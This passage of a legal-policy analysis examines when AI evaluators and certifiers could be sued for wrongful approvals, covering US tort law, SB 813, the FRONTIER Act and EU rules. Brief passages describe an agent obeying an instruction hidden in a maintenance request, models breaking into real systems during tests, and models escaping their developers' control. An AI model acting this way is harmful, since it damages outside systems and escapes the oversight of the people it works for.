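Researchers would also struggle to find out whether liability had worked. Suppose certifiers approve 40 frontier models a year, each approval has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, and new liability rules halve that chance, an enormous improvement. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be 67% under the old rules and 82% under the new ones. Lawmakers would therefore learn almost nothing from a decade without a disaster about whether the rules had made certifiers careful, and they could easily mistake luck for good testing.

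## How would a claim against an AI certifier fare in court?

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that maintains computer networks, and an engineer has to approve every change the agent makes. The developer wants to drop this step for routine changes, so it pays an evaluator $1 million to check whether that would be safe. The evaluator has the agent make 200 routine changes in a simulated office network and sees no serious mistakes. It certifies that the agent "can make routine changes without human approval". The developer shows the certificate to hospitals and investors, and removes the approval step.

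Three weeks later, the agent installs a routine update at a hospital and disables the whole network for three days. Doctors cannot open patients' records, and several patients are badly injured because they get the wrong drug or are treated too late. The patients lose $10 million and the hospital loses $20 million. Investors who bought new shares in the developer after reading the certificate lose $60 million when its customers leave.

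All of them would probably sue the developer first. They would have more reason to sue the evaluator too if the developer went bankrupt or had limited its liability by contract. No court appears to have decided such a case, so any prediction has to be based on the law on auditors and product certifiers.

### Patients, hospital and investors

The patients have the best chance of proving a duty of care because they suffered physical injuries. Under section 324A, it would not matter that they had never heard of the certificate, as long as the developer relied on it when removing the approval step.

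The patients could also show more easily than the injured lift passenger could that the evaluator's carelessness had increased the risk. The certificate led the developer to remove the approval step, so the patients were in more danger than if nobody had tested the agent. The evaluator's best reply would be that the developer had already decided to remove that step and wanted the certificate only for publicity.

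The hospital's claim depends on what it lost. If the agent ruined a scanner, that is physical damage. Lost income from cancelled operations is harder to recover because a court may treat it as pure economic loss. American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes, about whether wiped data counts as physical damage.

The hospital's best argument for recovering its financial losses is that it belonged to the limited group that section 552 protects. The evaluator knew that the developer would show the certificate to hospitals, which would use it to decide whether to let the agent work without approval. In New York, the hospital would probably also need to have dealt directly with the evaluator.

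The investors have the weakest claim. They would have to show that the evaluator knew the developer would use the certificate to raise money. Even then, the evaluator could argue that it had tested how the agent handles networks, not whether the developer's shares were worth their price. The investors' claim would be much stronger if the evaluator had agreed to address a copy of its report to them. Otherwise, they might have to rely on securities fraud law and prove that the evaluator was at least reckless.

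American policymakers have not settled whether AI auditors should be liable for faulty audits as "public fiduciaries" as well as to their clients. NTIA, a federal agency that advises the president on technology policy, raised the question in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) and expected courts, agencies and legislatures to answer it.

### What would a careful evaluator have done?

Farley and Lansang complain in *AI Auditing* (2025) that the field has no universally accepted standards, so the evaluator could argue that its 200 tests were as thorough as anyone else's.

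The claimants' best answer is that a practice can be careless even if the whole industry follows it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but the judges thought a careful owner would have. Because radios were cheap and known to work, the case would help the claimants most if the evaluator had skipped a test that was equally cheap and well understood.

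The claimants could also use the evaluator's own procedures against it. If its handbook told staff to test agents in a copy of the customer's network, a jury could see without an industry standard that testing in a simulated office network was not good enough. The handbook might well be confidential, but the claimants could demand it once the lawsuit was under way.

Published proposals for better audits would also help the claimant. Farley and Lansang want auditors to examine a system's data, its model and how people deploy it. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws the wrong conclusion about a whole system from a test of one part. An expert witness could cite both works to argue that tests in an office network could not show whether the agent was safe in a hospital. But the evaluator's lawyers would point out that Brundage and colleagues call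 their plan "deliberately ambitious", which suggests it goes beyond what careful evaluators do today.

Some flaws may be undetectable with current tests. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, told NTIA that making auditors fully liable would wrongly assume they can audit for novel risks. It preferred to divide liability among developers, auditors and the companies that use AI. Its objection is good if the agent had an ability that nobody knew how to test for, but much weaker here, because network engineers have always known that a routine update can disable a network.

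The evaluator might also blame limited access, for example if the developer let it use the agent but withheld records of earlier mistakes. The claimants could answer that an auditor that cannot get enough evidence is supposed to say so in its opinion or refuse to give one, so the evaluator was careless to give unqualified approval without seeing the records, even if it ran its 200 tests perfectly. This answer would not work if the developer had handed over convincing forgeries.

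### Would more tests have found the flaw?

Suppose the agent makes the disastrous mistake in one in 1,000 routine changes, and the tests resemble real use. The chance of seeing the mistake at least once in 200 tests is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Claimants usually have to show that careful work would more likely than not have prevented their loss. If a careful evaluator would have run 200 tests, it would probably have missed the flaw, so the patients would have trouble blaming the testing even if this evaluator had run no tests.

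The patients could argue that a careful evaluator would have run at least 700 tests, which would raise the chance to just over 50%. With 2,000 tests, it would be about 86%. Some American states let patients win damages for losing a chance of recovery because of a doctor's mistake, but courts have seldom extended that rule to other kinds of case.

A better argument would be that the evaluator promised too much, rather than that it ran too few tests. An agent that fails once in every 100 changes would still pass all 200 tests about 13% of the time. At 50 changes a day, the hospital's agent would then cause an accident every two days on average. A careful evaluator would have known that 200 clean tests could not show the agent was safe to leave alone, and would not have promised that it was.

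The patients would then only have to show that the developer would have kept the approval step if the evaluator had refused. The developer's emails might settle this. If a manager had written that removing the step depended on a good result, the patients would have evidence nearly as useful as the fraudster's testimony in the Colonial Bank case. An email saying that the developer would go ahead whatever the evaluator found could ruin their claim.

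### An update, an attack or a reckless client

Suppose the developer had updated the agent's model ten days before the accident. The evaluator would argue that it had approved a different system. A financial audit covers a past year that the client can no longer change, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks.

The patients' best answer would be to rerun the old version. If it makes the same mistake, the update did not introduce the flaw. But they can do this only if the developer kept the old version and the evaluator kept its test setup, and neither would have much reason to unless a law or contract required it.

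If the update did introduce the flaw, the patients would have to argue that the evaluator knew updates were coming and still gave a certificate with no expiry date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. An evaluator that heard about the update and left its certificate online would be in a position similar to that of the plumbing association that kept a failed pipe in its directory. An evaluator that never heard about the update would be harder to blame, unless it had promised to monitor the agent.

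Evaluators also take a risk when they rely on a developer's promised repairs. Farley and Lansang imagine a company whose AI tool adds tasteless polls to news stories. The company bans certain words, assumes this solved the problem and never checks the system again. An evaluator that approved such a repair without repeating its tests could hardly claim that the developer had surprised it.

Now suppose a criminal caused the accident by hiding an instruction in a maintenance request, which the agent obeyed. Courts often refuse to hold a careless person responsible for someone else's deliberate crime, but they make an exception if guarding against that kind of crime was part of the person's job. A security guard who leaves a warehouse unlocked, for example, can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. If the evaluator had agreed to test whether hidden instructions could fool the agent, the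 patients could argue that this exception applies. But if it had agreed to look only for ordinary mistakes, a court might decide that the attack was outside what it had agreed to test for, as the California court decided about asbestos in *Dekens*.

The developer's decision to remove the approval step also came between the certificate and the injuries. The patients could reply that the certificate was meant to help the developer make this decision. That reply would not help them if the developer had removed approval for every change, including major ones, or had hidden a similar accident at another hospital, because either would go well beyond what the evaluator approved.

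### How much the evaluator would pay

The plaintiffs could also struggle to prove their losses. A patient who was already very ill might have died even if the network had worked. The hospital may have carried out many of the cancelled operations a month later, in which case it would not have lost all the income from them. The investors would have to separate the effect of the accident from everything else that lowered the developer's value.

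A jury might also divide the blame. Suppose it finds the developer 60% responsible, the hospital 25% because it had no backup system, and the evaluator 15%. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the evaluator would owe the patients $1.5 million of their $10 million. If only the patients could sue, the evaluator would have to put its chance of paying above two in three before its expected damages exceeded its $1 million fee. In a state that makes any defendant pay whatever the others can't, the evaluator might owe the full $10 million, and any chance above 10% would be enough.

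A liability cap in the evaluator's contract would normally limit only what the evaluator owed the developer. The patients never agreed to the cap, so they could still claim their full losses.

### "Passed 200 tests" or "trustworthy"

The evaluator could have reported only that version 3.1 of the agent made 200 routine changes in a simulated office network without disabling any service, and that nobody had tested it on hospital networks or against attacks. This would have been true, and a hospital engineer could have seen at once what the tests left out. The patients would struggle to show that such a report led the developer to remove the approval step, so the evaluator would probably win.

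Even a narrow report can mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the agent had failed two other tests and the evaluator left them out of the report at the developer's request. Every remaining sentence might be true, but the claimants could argue that the report as a whole was fraudulent. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether someone has softened or withheld a bad result. The claimants might therefore learn of the missing tests only from the evaluator's files.

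At the other extreme, the evaluator might have called the agent "trustworthy". Most readers would take this to cover hospitals, attacks and perhaps later versions. The evaluator would struggle, as Hearst did, to argue that it had promised less. It could still argue that the word expressed an opinion too vague to be false. The claimants' best response would be to argue, as the Australian councils did, that the opinion implied reasonable grounds, which 200 office tests did not provide.

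The certificate in the example may be riskier for the evaluator than either of these. It recommends a specific decision, so a court can ask whether the tests supported that decision and whether the developer followed the advice. An evaluator worried only about lawsuits might prefer vague praise to a clear recommendation, even though the recommendation is more useful to a buyer deciding how closely to supervise the agent.

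The developer could also turn a narrow report into a broad claim by advertising the agent as "independently certified safe". The evaluator would not have written those words, but its legal position would be worse if it had seen the advertisement and said nothing. It could reduce this risk with a contract that requires its approval for any publicity using its name.

Proposals for standard certificates involve the same trade-off between brevity and precision. Langenbucher suggests short certificates or scores for individual systems, with testing methods and standards disclosed separately in aggregate. Buyers could compare scores easily, but many would read a score of 92 without looking up the methods. Brundage and colleagues prefer standard reports that set out the scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. Putting the scope and expiry date on the same page as a score would show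 buyers what the evaluator had tested and courts what it had promised.

### If a government institute had tested the agent

The claimants would face further obstacles if the evaluator belonged to the US government, which people can sue only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims, but not claims over decisions in which officials had to weigh policy considerations.

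In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected claims over a fatal fire on a Boeing 707 whose design the government had certified. Aviation officials had decided to only spot-check the manufacturer's work, and the court would not second-guess how they used their limited staff. A federal AI institute could likewise argue that it had to choose which dangers to test for.

The claimants' best answer comes from *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), in which a baby caught polio from a vaccine. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the law required. The Supreme Court let the case continue because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule. The patients could use the same argument if a law required a federal institute to run a particular test before approving an agent and the institute skipped it, but they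 would probably lose if the institute's staff were free to design their own tests.

The Act also bars claims based on misrepresentation, even if it was only careless, which would be another problem for the hospital and the investors. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court used this exception to reject the claim of a home buyer who had overpaid because of a careless government appraisal. Courts have applied it mainly to financial losses, so it is less likely to block the patients' claims.

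Britain has no equally broad exceptions. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue departments for negligence. But English courts seldom hold a public body liable for failing to protect people from a danger someone else created, unless it took on responsibility for them. For example, the claim against a public body over arsenic in Bangladeshi wells failed.

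### Has anyone sued an AI evaluator?

There seems to be no publicly known lawsuit against an evaluator for wrongly approving an AI model. A news search found no suits against Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, but it did not cover court records or other evaluators, so it is weak evidence that no such case exists.

The closest known case is about security certificates. In April 2026 Heidi White and Kristen Beltran sued Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, over the theft of personal data. They also sued Delve, a compliance company, and the maker of LiteLLM, a widely used software library. According to ComplianceHub, hackers had published malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes and let them into Mercor's systems. LiteLLM's maker had obtained its security certificates through Delve. The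 complaint alleges that Delve produced at least 494 fabricated compliance reports, with the auditors' conclusions written before customers had supplied any evidence.

These allegations are unproven, and causation may be difficult to prove. Mercor was not Delve's customer. The plaintiffs may have to show that Mercor trusted LiteLLM because of its certificates, and that an honest audit would have kept the hackers from taking over the account used to publish it. Even if they won, the case would do little to settle whether honest evaluators are liable for testing too little, because the complaint accuses Delve of faking the work.

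Several AI tests have caused harm before any approval was given. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real computer systems during tests by Irregular. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but setup mistakes left them connected to the internet. One Anthropic model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. None of the four companies would say whether the victims were considering legal action.

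If those victims sued Irregular, they could argue that it had carelessly given a hacking model access to the internet. They would not need to show that anyone had relied on a certificate, so causation would be much simpler than in the hospital example. Irregular might blame its client, since Anthropic attributed its own incidents to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies.

A current lawsuit also concerns harm during a test, but it names only the developer. In September 2026 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other companies' systems without permission, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. It relies on California's laws against hacking and unfair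 competition, and says it had to spend its own resources responding to the attack (Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

Lawsuits like these could make evaluators isolate their test systems more carefully. The lawsuits would do much less to prevent wrongful approvals, because an evaluator can run a perfectly isolated test and still approve a dangerous model.

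## What do new AI laws say about the liability of auditors and certifiers?

Courts have worked out the liability of auditors and product certifiers case by case. Lawmakers could settle much of it for AI certifiers in advance by specifying by statute who may sue them and for what. A statute can also protect a developer that holds a certificate, or let officials punish a careless certifier without waiting for a victim to sue.

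The main measures of 2025 and 2026 differ widely. California passed SB 813, a law on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that assess AI systems or their developers. A U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the largest developers to hire an IVO. The EU's AI Act regulates notified bodies, and six technology companies promised outside audits in a voluntary accord with the White House.

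| Measure | Does a favourable assessment protect the developer? | Can people sue the certifier? | What else can happen to the certifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (law) | Only as evidence | Yes, under ordinary law | Loss of its state designation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), licensed IVOs | No | After a catastrophe, only over deaths or serious injuries from wilful misconduct | Loss of its licence |
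| FRONTIER Act (bill), compliance auditors | No | Yes, under ordinary law | No penalty in the bill |
| EU AI Act (law) | Only as evidence | Depends on national law | Fines and loss of its designation |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No | Yes, under ordinary law | Nothing |

"Ordinary law" here means the rules on negligence, contract and fraud that courts already apply to auditors and certifiers, with all their obstacles.

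### The shield that California dropped

The 2025 draft of SB 813 would have let private bodies chosen by the state's attorney general certify AI systems. A developer whose certified system later injured someone could have used the certificate as a defence in court. In the hospital example, this defence might have ended the patients' claim against the developer and left the evaluator as the main party they could sue.

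Legislators removed the shield from SB 813 and passed the amended bill. The state senate approved the final changes by 37 votes to none on 30 August 2026, and the governor signed the act on 9 September. Some commentary incorrectly describes the bill as having failed.

Section 8898.4 of the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), covers lawsuits over harm from an AI system. In such a lawsuit, the fact that an auditor followed one of the standards identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can therefore tell the jury about its audit, but the jury can still find the developer careless. The audit may even hurt the developer. If the auditor warned that the agent should not work without human approval and the developer then removed the approval step, the patients would want the jury to read the audit report.

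This provision covers lawsuits over the "development, modification, or use" of an AI system, which normally means claims against a developer or a company that uses its system. The act doesn't mention claims against IVOs, either to grant them immunity or to create a new right to sue them, so California's existing case law would govern those claims. An injured patient could rely on section 324A, as the plaintiffs in *Dekens* tried to do, while a lender that lost money would have to satisfy the stricter rules in *Bily*.

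The act might still make a negligence claim easier to prove. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for IVOs, after considering existing standards and consulting AI engineers and safety experts. Expert witnesses could then compare an IVO's work with those criteria. But under section 8898.4, the act does not establish liability "solely for failure to comply" with a standard, so a claimant would also have to show that the IVO's departure from the standard was careless and caused the harm.

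The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. Grounds to consider include false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Losing the designation is a limited threat, because the act does not stop firms without one from auditing AI systems. An IVO would lose the state's endorsement of its expertise but could apparently keep working as an ordinary auditor.

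The act does not require developers to hire an IVO, so a developer that expects a bad result can avoid the assessment. Developers may pay their own assessors at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This rule removes only the most direct incentive to approve a system.

AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct. A public register can help a victim or a future client learn of earlier complaints, but it does not give the victim a legal claim. Connecticut chose to begin with a pilot programme in 2026.

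### Two kinds of outsider in the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would go much further than California's act by making outside assessments compulsory. It covers *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would create two separate roles for outsiders.

The bill would require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether the developer had followed its own published safety plan, which the bill calls a frontier AI framework. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

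A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a licensed IVO. The IVO would decide whether the developer's safety plan and precautions were good enough, and report to the developer and the Department of Commerce at least every six months. The person in charge of the assessment would have to sign a statement that the report was accurate, left out nothing material and came from an assessor without conflicts of interest.

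If new information or a change to the model invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the bill also requires the IVO to tell the developer and the department within seven days. The IVO has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce about an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

But the developer does not need the IVO's approval before releasing a model. It must hire an IVO, give it access and respond to its findings, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill contains no general penalty for failing to fix a known weakness. A negative report from an IVO would therefore stop a release only if the developer chose to act on it, or if the danger was serious enough for the Secretary to step in.

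### What the immunity covers

Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act makes licensed IVOs "immune from suit and liability under Federal and State law" for losses from certain catastrophes. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, doesn't mention this immunity.

It applies when a *catastrophic risk* materialises in a model that the IVO has assessed. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

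The immunity covers only very large harms, so most failures of AI systems would not qualify. A biased hiring tool falls outside the definition, as does a hospital accident that badly hurts several patients. An IVO could still be sued over either under state law.

Suppose criminals use a model to build a biological weapon, a careful IVO would have foreseen that the model could help them do it, and each death is a loss of $5 million. If the weapon kills 40 people, the families can try to sue the IVO for up to $200 million. If it kills 60, the loss is $300 million, but the IVO owes nothing for its carelessness. Its lawyers might claim immunity in the smaller case too, by arguing that the deaths were "relating to" a catastrophic risk. The families would answer that a risk of more than 50 casualties has not materialised when 40 people die.

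The immunity would apply only if the catastrophe was "foreseeable", so an IVO seeking it would need to argue that the harm could have been foreseen. Defendants in negligence cases usually argue the opposite. If the catastrophe was not foreseeable, the families would probably lose even without the immunity, because negligence law does not make people pay for harm they could not have foreseen.

Once a catastrophe qualifies, the immunity covers "all claims for loss", including claims by businesses, property owners and investors, and apparently by the developer that paid for the assessment. The immunity depends on whether the IVO had a licence when it made the assessment, so an IVO that later lost its licence would still be immune.

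The annual compliance auditors get no such protection, since section 5(q) mentions only licensed IVOs. But a firm that did both jobs for a developer could argue that the immunity also covered its audit, because the clause applies if the firm assessed the model as an IVO, regardless of which piece of its work was careless. The bill also says that a specialist hired by an IVO stands "in the place of" the IVO and takes on its obligations, but it doesn't say whether the specialist shares the IVO's immunity.

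### The one claim that would survive

The only exception in the bill is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from a 2005 law that protects companies making vaccines and other medical products for public health emergencies. Under that law, the defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was very likely to outweigh the benefit. Congress specified that this is harder to prove than negligence or recklessness.

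An IVO that knowingly signed a false report to keep a client might meet this test, but one that barely looked at the model almost certainly would not. French courts found the classification society RINA reckless in the *Erika* case, but that degree of recklessness would not be enough under this bill.

The claimant also has to prove both the misconduct and its link to the injury by clear and convincing evidence, the high standard that public figures face when they sue for defamation. An IVO that followed the bill and the department's regulations, guidelines and recommendations cannot be guilty of wilful misconduct. So if the department's rules require too little testing, an IVO can do only that much and still be safe from every claim.

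Only federal courts could hear these cases, and the claimant could not demand the IVO's documents until the court had rejected any motion to dismiss. Investors who sue auditors for securities fraud face a similar rule, but it is an even bigger problem here because the claimant has to show what the IVO intended, and the best evidence would usually be in its emails and test records. The bill requires IVOs to keep the records behind each report for only five years. A federal judge ruled on PwC's audits of Colonial Bank about 14 years after the earliest year for which she found them deficient.

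The exception covers only people who die or suffer serious physical injury. Suppose a developer bribes an IVO to approve a dangerous model, which then carries out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property without hurting anyone. The owners could not sue the IVO, even if they had a recording of the bribe. Prosecutors could still bring charges, since knowingly giving false information to a federal agency is a crime.

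The FRONTIER Act does not cap the damages a successful claimant could recover, and mostly leaves the details to the law of the state where the misconduct took place. It provides no other source of compensation, whereas the 2005 law paired its immunity with a public fund for people injured by the protected products. Victims of a catastrophe could still sue the developer, because an IVO's approval gives the developer no defence.

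### The licence as the main threat

Since lawsuits would rarely succeed, the bill relies on the department's power to revoke an IVO's licence. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill, saying that verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes" and that the government could remove those whose work proved inadequate.

The department must revoke an IVO's licence if models that the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, even if the IVO was careful and nobody could have found the flaw. The IVO can keep its licence only if it shows that it had identified the flaw and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure occurred because the developer ignored the recommendation. Other grounds for revocation include outdated methods and a loss of independence from the AI industry.

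But an accident would not by itself prove that the protection was inadequate. Under the bill, protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. After a disaster, an IVO could argue that the model's benefits in medicine and science had justified a small risk of catastrophe. Officials would have to decide whether the IVO had misjudged that risk or the disaster was bad luck.

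In the earlier example, a one-in-thirty chance of paying $30 million was enough to cancel a $1 million gain from a wrongful approval. The threat of losing a licence that would bring in $30 million of future profit would deter the IVO equally well, if the department was as likely to revoke the licence as a court was to award the damages. Revocation would be a weaker deterrent than those damages for a small firm whose licence is worth $3 million.

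The bill also forbids IVOs to knowingly make material misrepresentations, but the civil fines in section 5 apply only to developers. The department therefore has few options short of revocation, which it may be as reluctant to use as prosecutors were to indict KPMG. The bill partly anticipates a shortage of IVOs, since it calls for Congress's audit agency to report every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand.

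### What would happen to state law

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the frontier-safety laws it means. Most of SB 813 would probably survive because it does not require developers to do anything.

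Section 9 exempts general state laws that do not single out AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence law. The threat to negligence claims against certifiers comes from the immunity in section 5, which applies directly to state law. If Congress dropped section 9 and kept section 5, states could pass whatever audit rules they liked, but families still could not sue a careless IVO after a catastrophe.

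The bill is not law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees that day and lists no later action. The two sponsors had earlier published a broader discussion draft. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft already included IVOs and would have restricted state laws for three years. The bill's restriction on state laws has no time limit.

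The bill's prospects changed in November, when the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reports. The text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version contains "floor preemption", meaning that federal law would set a minimum and stronger state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. They also mention new audit requirements for AI systems that help to build other AI systems.

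None of these accounts says whether the immunity remains. Floor preemption would not necessarily weaken it, because a state law letting victims sue an IVO would still conflict with a federal rule barring the suit. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors would have to introduce a new one.

### A promise to hire auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

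The accord therefore doesn't give victims a claim against auditors or give auditors immunity. An auditor hired because of the accord would be in the same position as the evaluator in the hospital example. The accord might affect liability indirectly if companies advertise their audits and customers come to rely on them. A company that falsely said it had passed an audit could also face a claim under existing laws against deceptive advertising.

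### Whom does a notified body's insurance protect?

The EU's AI Act requires assessments before certain high-risk systems go on sale, but developers can do most of them themselves, including those for hiring tools and software that scores loan applicants. Outside certifiers, called notified bodies, assess some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and AI in products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices. They do not approve general-purpose models. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

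The EU AI Act gives people harmed by an AI system no right to sue a notified body. But Article 31(9) requires notified bodies to take out "appropriate liability insurance" for their assessments, unless their member state accepts liability or carries out the assessments itself. The article sets no minimum amount and does not specify whose claims the insurance must cover.

The duty to carry insurance may be meant to protect the public. A developer that hires a notified body hardly needs the law's protection because it can require insurance in its contract, but an injured patient has no contract with that body. Governments make drivers buy insurance for a similar reason, mainly to protect the people they might hit.

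The opposing view is that insurance only pays for liability that another rule creates. A notified body can owe its client money for breach of contract, so the duty to insure has a purpose even if nobody else can sue. The old EU rules on medical devices contained a nearly identical duty, yet the court in *Schmitt* still left patients' claims to national law.

The second view fits the text better. Article 31(9) shows that lawmakers expected notified bodies to be liable to somebody, and a national court could cite it in support of a victim's claim. But the victim would still need a separate rule that makes the notified body liable. The article also doesn't guarantee that the policy will cover the victim. PIP's own insurer, for example, paid only for injuries treated in France. National authorities could reduce this problem by treating a policy as "appropriate" only if it covered every country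 where developers sell the systems that the body approves.

The AI Act is clearer about public penalties. Authorities can suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. A testing group with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €60 million, but a specialist with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. If the specialist expected a single client to bring in €1 million over several years, the fine alone would not deter it from wrongly approving that client's system, even if it was certain to be caught.

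Developers also face fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving false or misleading answers to a notified body's questions. This may help an honest certifier more than the threat of being sued does, since a company like PIP that hides its records would risk a fine even if nobody got hurt.

### Strict liability stops at the developer

The EU has also rewritten its law on defective products. The new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for injury, damage to private property or loss of private data without proving that anyone was careless, but they must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

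The directive places this liability mainly on manufacturers, which it defines as those who develop a product, have it made for them, or put their name or trademark on it and present themselves as its maker. A certifier does none of these things, because its name on a certificate identifies it as someone other than the developer who examined the system. Importers, some sellers and companies that substantially modify a product can also be liable, but the directive does not include certifiers. The California court likewise refused to hold Hearst strictly liable for the slippery shoes.

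The directive could cover a certifier that supplied part of the product. Suppose an evaluator also sells a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and the developer builds it into the system. If a defect in the filter injures someone, the evaluator may be liable as the manufacturer of a component. Its approval of the rest of the system would still fall outside the directive.

The directive does not list certification as a defence for developers, but a court can consider whether the product met safety requirements, and an independent assessment may help show that it did. The developer also cannot reduce what it owes a victim by blaming a third party such as a careless certifier. It has to pay the victim in full and then try to recover part of the money under national law. If a court ordered a developer to pay €10 million and the certifier was 30% to blame, the developer might seek €3 million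 from the certifier. It would get less if their contract contained an enforceable cap below that amount.

Lawsuits by developers could put more pressure on certifiers than lawsuits by victims, because a developer knows what the certifier tested, has a contract with it and can afford lawyers. But the developer is also the party most likely to have wanted a lenient approval, and a developer that had misled the certifier would have little chance of recovering anything.

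### What the withdrawn directive left to national law

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal later that year.

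The proposal was aimed mainly at the developers and users of AI systems. It might have helped some people sue a certifier, but only if they first showed that the certifier had broken a duty meant to protect them. The law on certifiers' liability might therefore have had a gap even if the proposal had not been withdrawn. The withdrawal also ended the main attempt to make national rules on fault more alike for AI.

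German and French courts can therefore keep disagreeing about the liability of notified bodies, as they did over TÜV Rheinland. A certifier cannot always avoid the stricter country's law by setting up in the more lenient one, because EU rules usually apply the law of the place where the harm occurs. A French patient may be able to sue under French law a German body that approved a medical AI system for sale across Europe.

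That patient would find it easier to get evidence from the developer than from the certifier. In a claim under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. This rule does not cover the certifier's test records and emails. To see them, the patient has to rely on national procedural rules, which in many European countries give claimants much less access to the other side's files than American courts do.

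## Could any certifier pay for an AI catastrophe?

A patient who obtains a certifier's records and wins in court can still collect only what the certifier and its insurer have. This limit weakens deterrence, because a certifier that could never pay for a disaster has less to lose by allowing one.

Economists call a party that cannot pay the full damages *judgment-proof*. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) explains how such a party behaves. Someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it could cost only $30,000. The other $70,000 falls on the victims and does not affect how careful that person decides to be.

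Suppose a certifier has assets *A* and could be liable for harm *L*. It can pay no more than the smaller of the two, so the condition for refusing a wrongful approval becomes

*G* < *p* × min(*A*, *L*) + *R*

As before, *G* is what the certifier gains by approving, *p* is the chance that it ends up liable, and *R* is the loss of reputation it expects. Once the harm exceeds the certifier's assets, the damages it would pay stop increasing. A certifier with $20 million would pay the same amount for a $20 million accident as for a $10 billion one.

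### A test worth ten times its price

In an illustrative example, a certifier with $20 million in assets and insurance is examining a model that could cause $10 billion of harm. An extra test would cost $1 million and reduce the chance of that harm from 0.3% to 0.2%.

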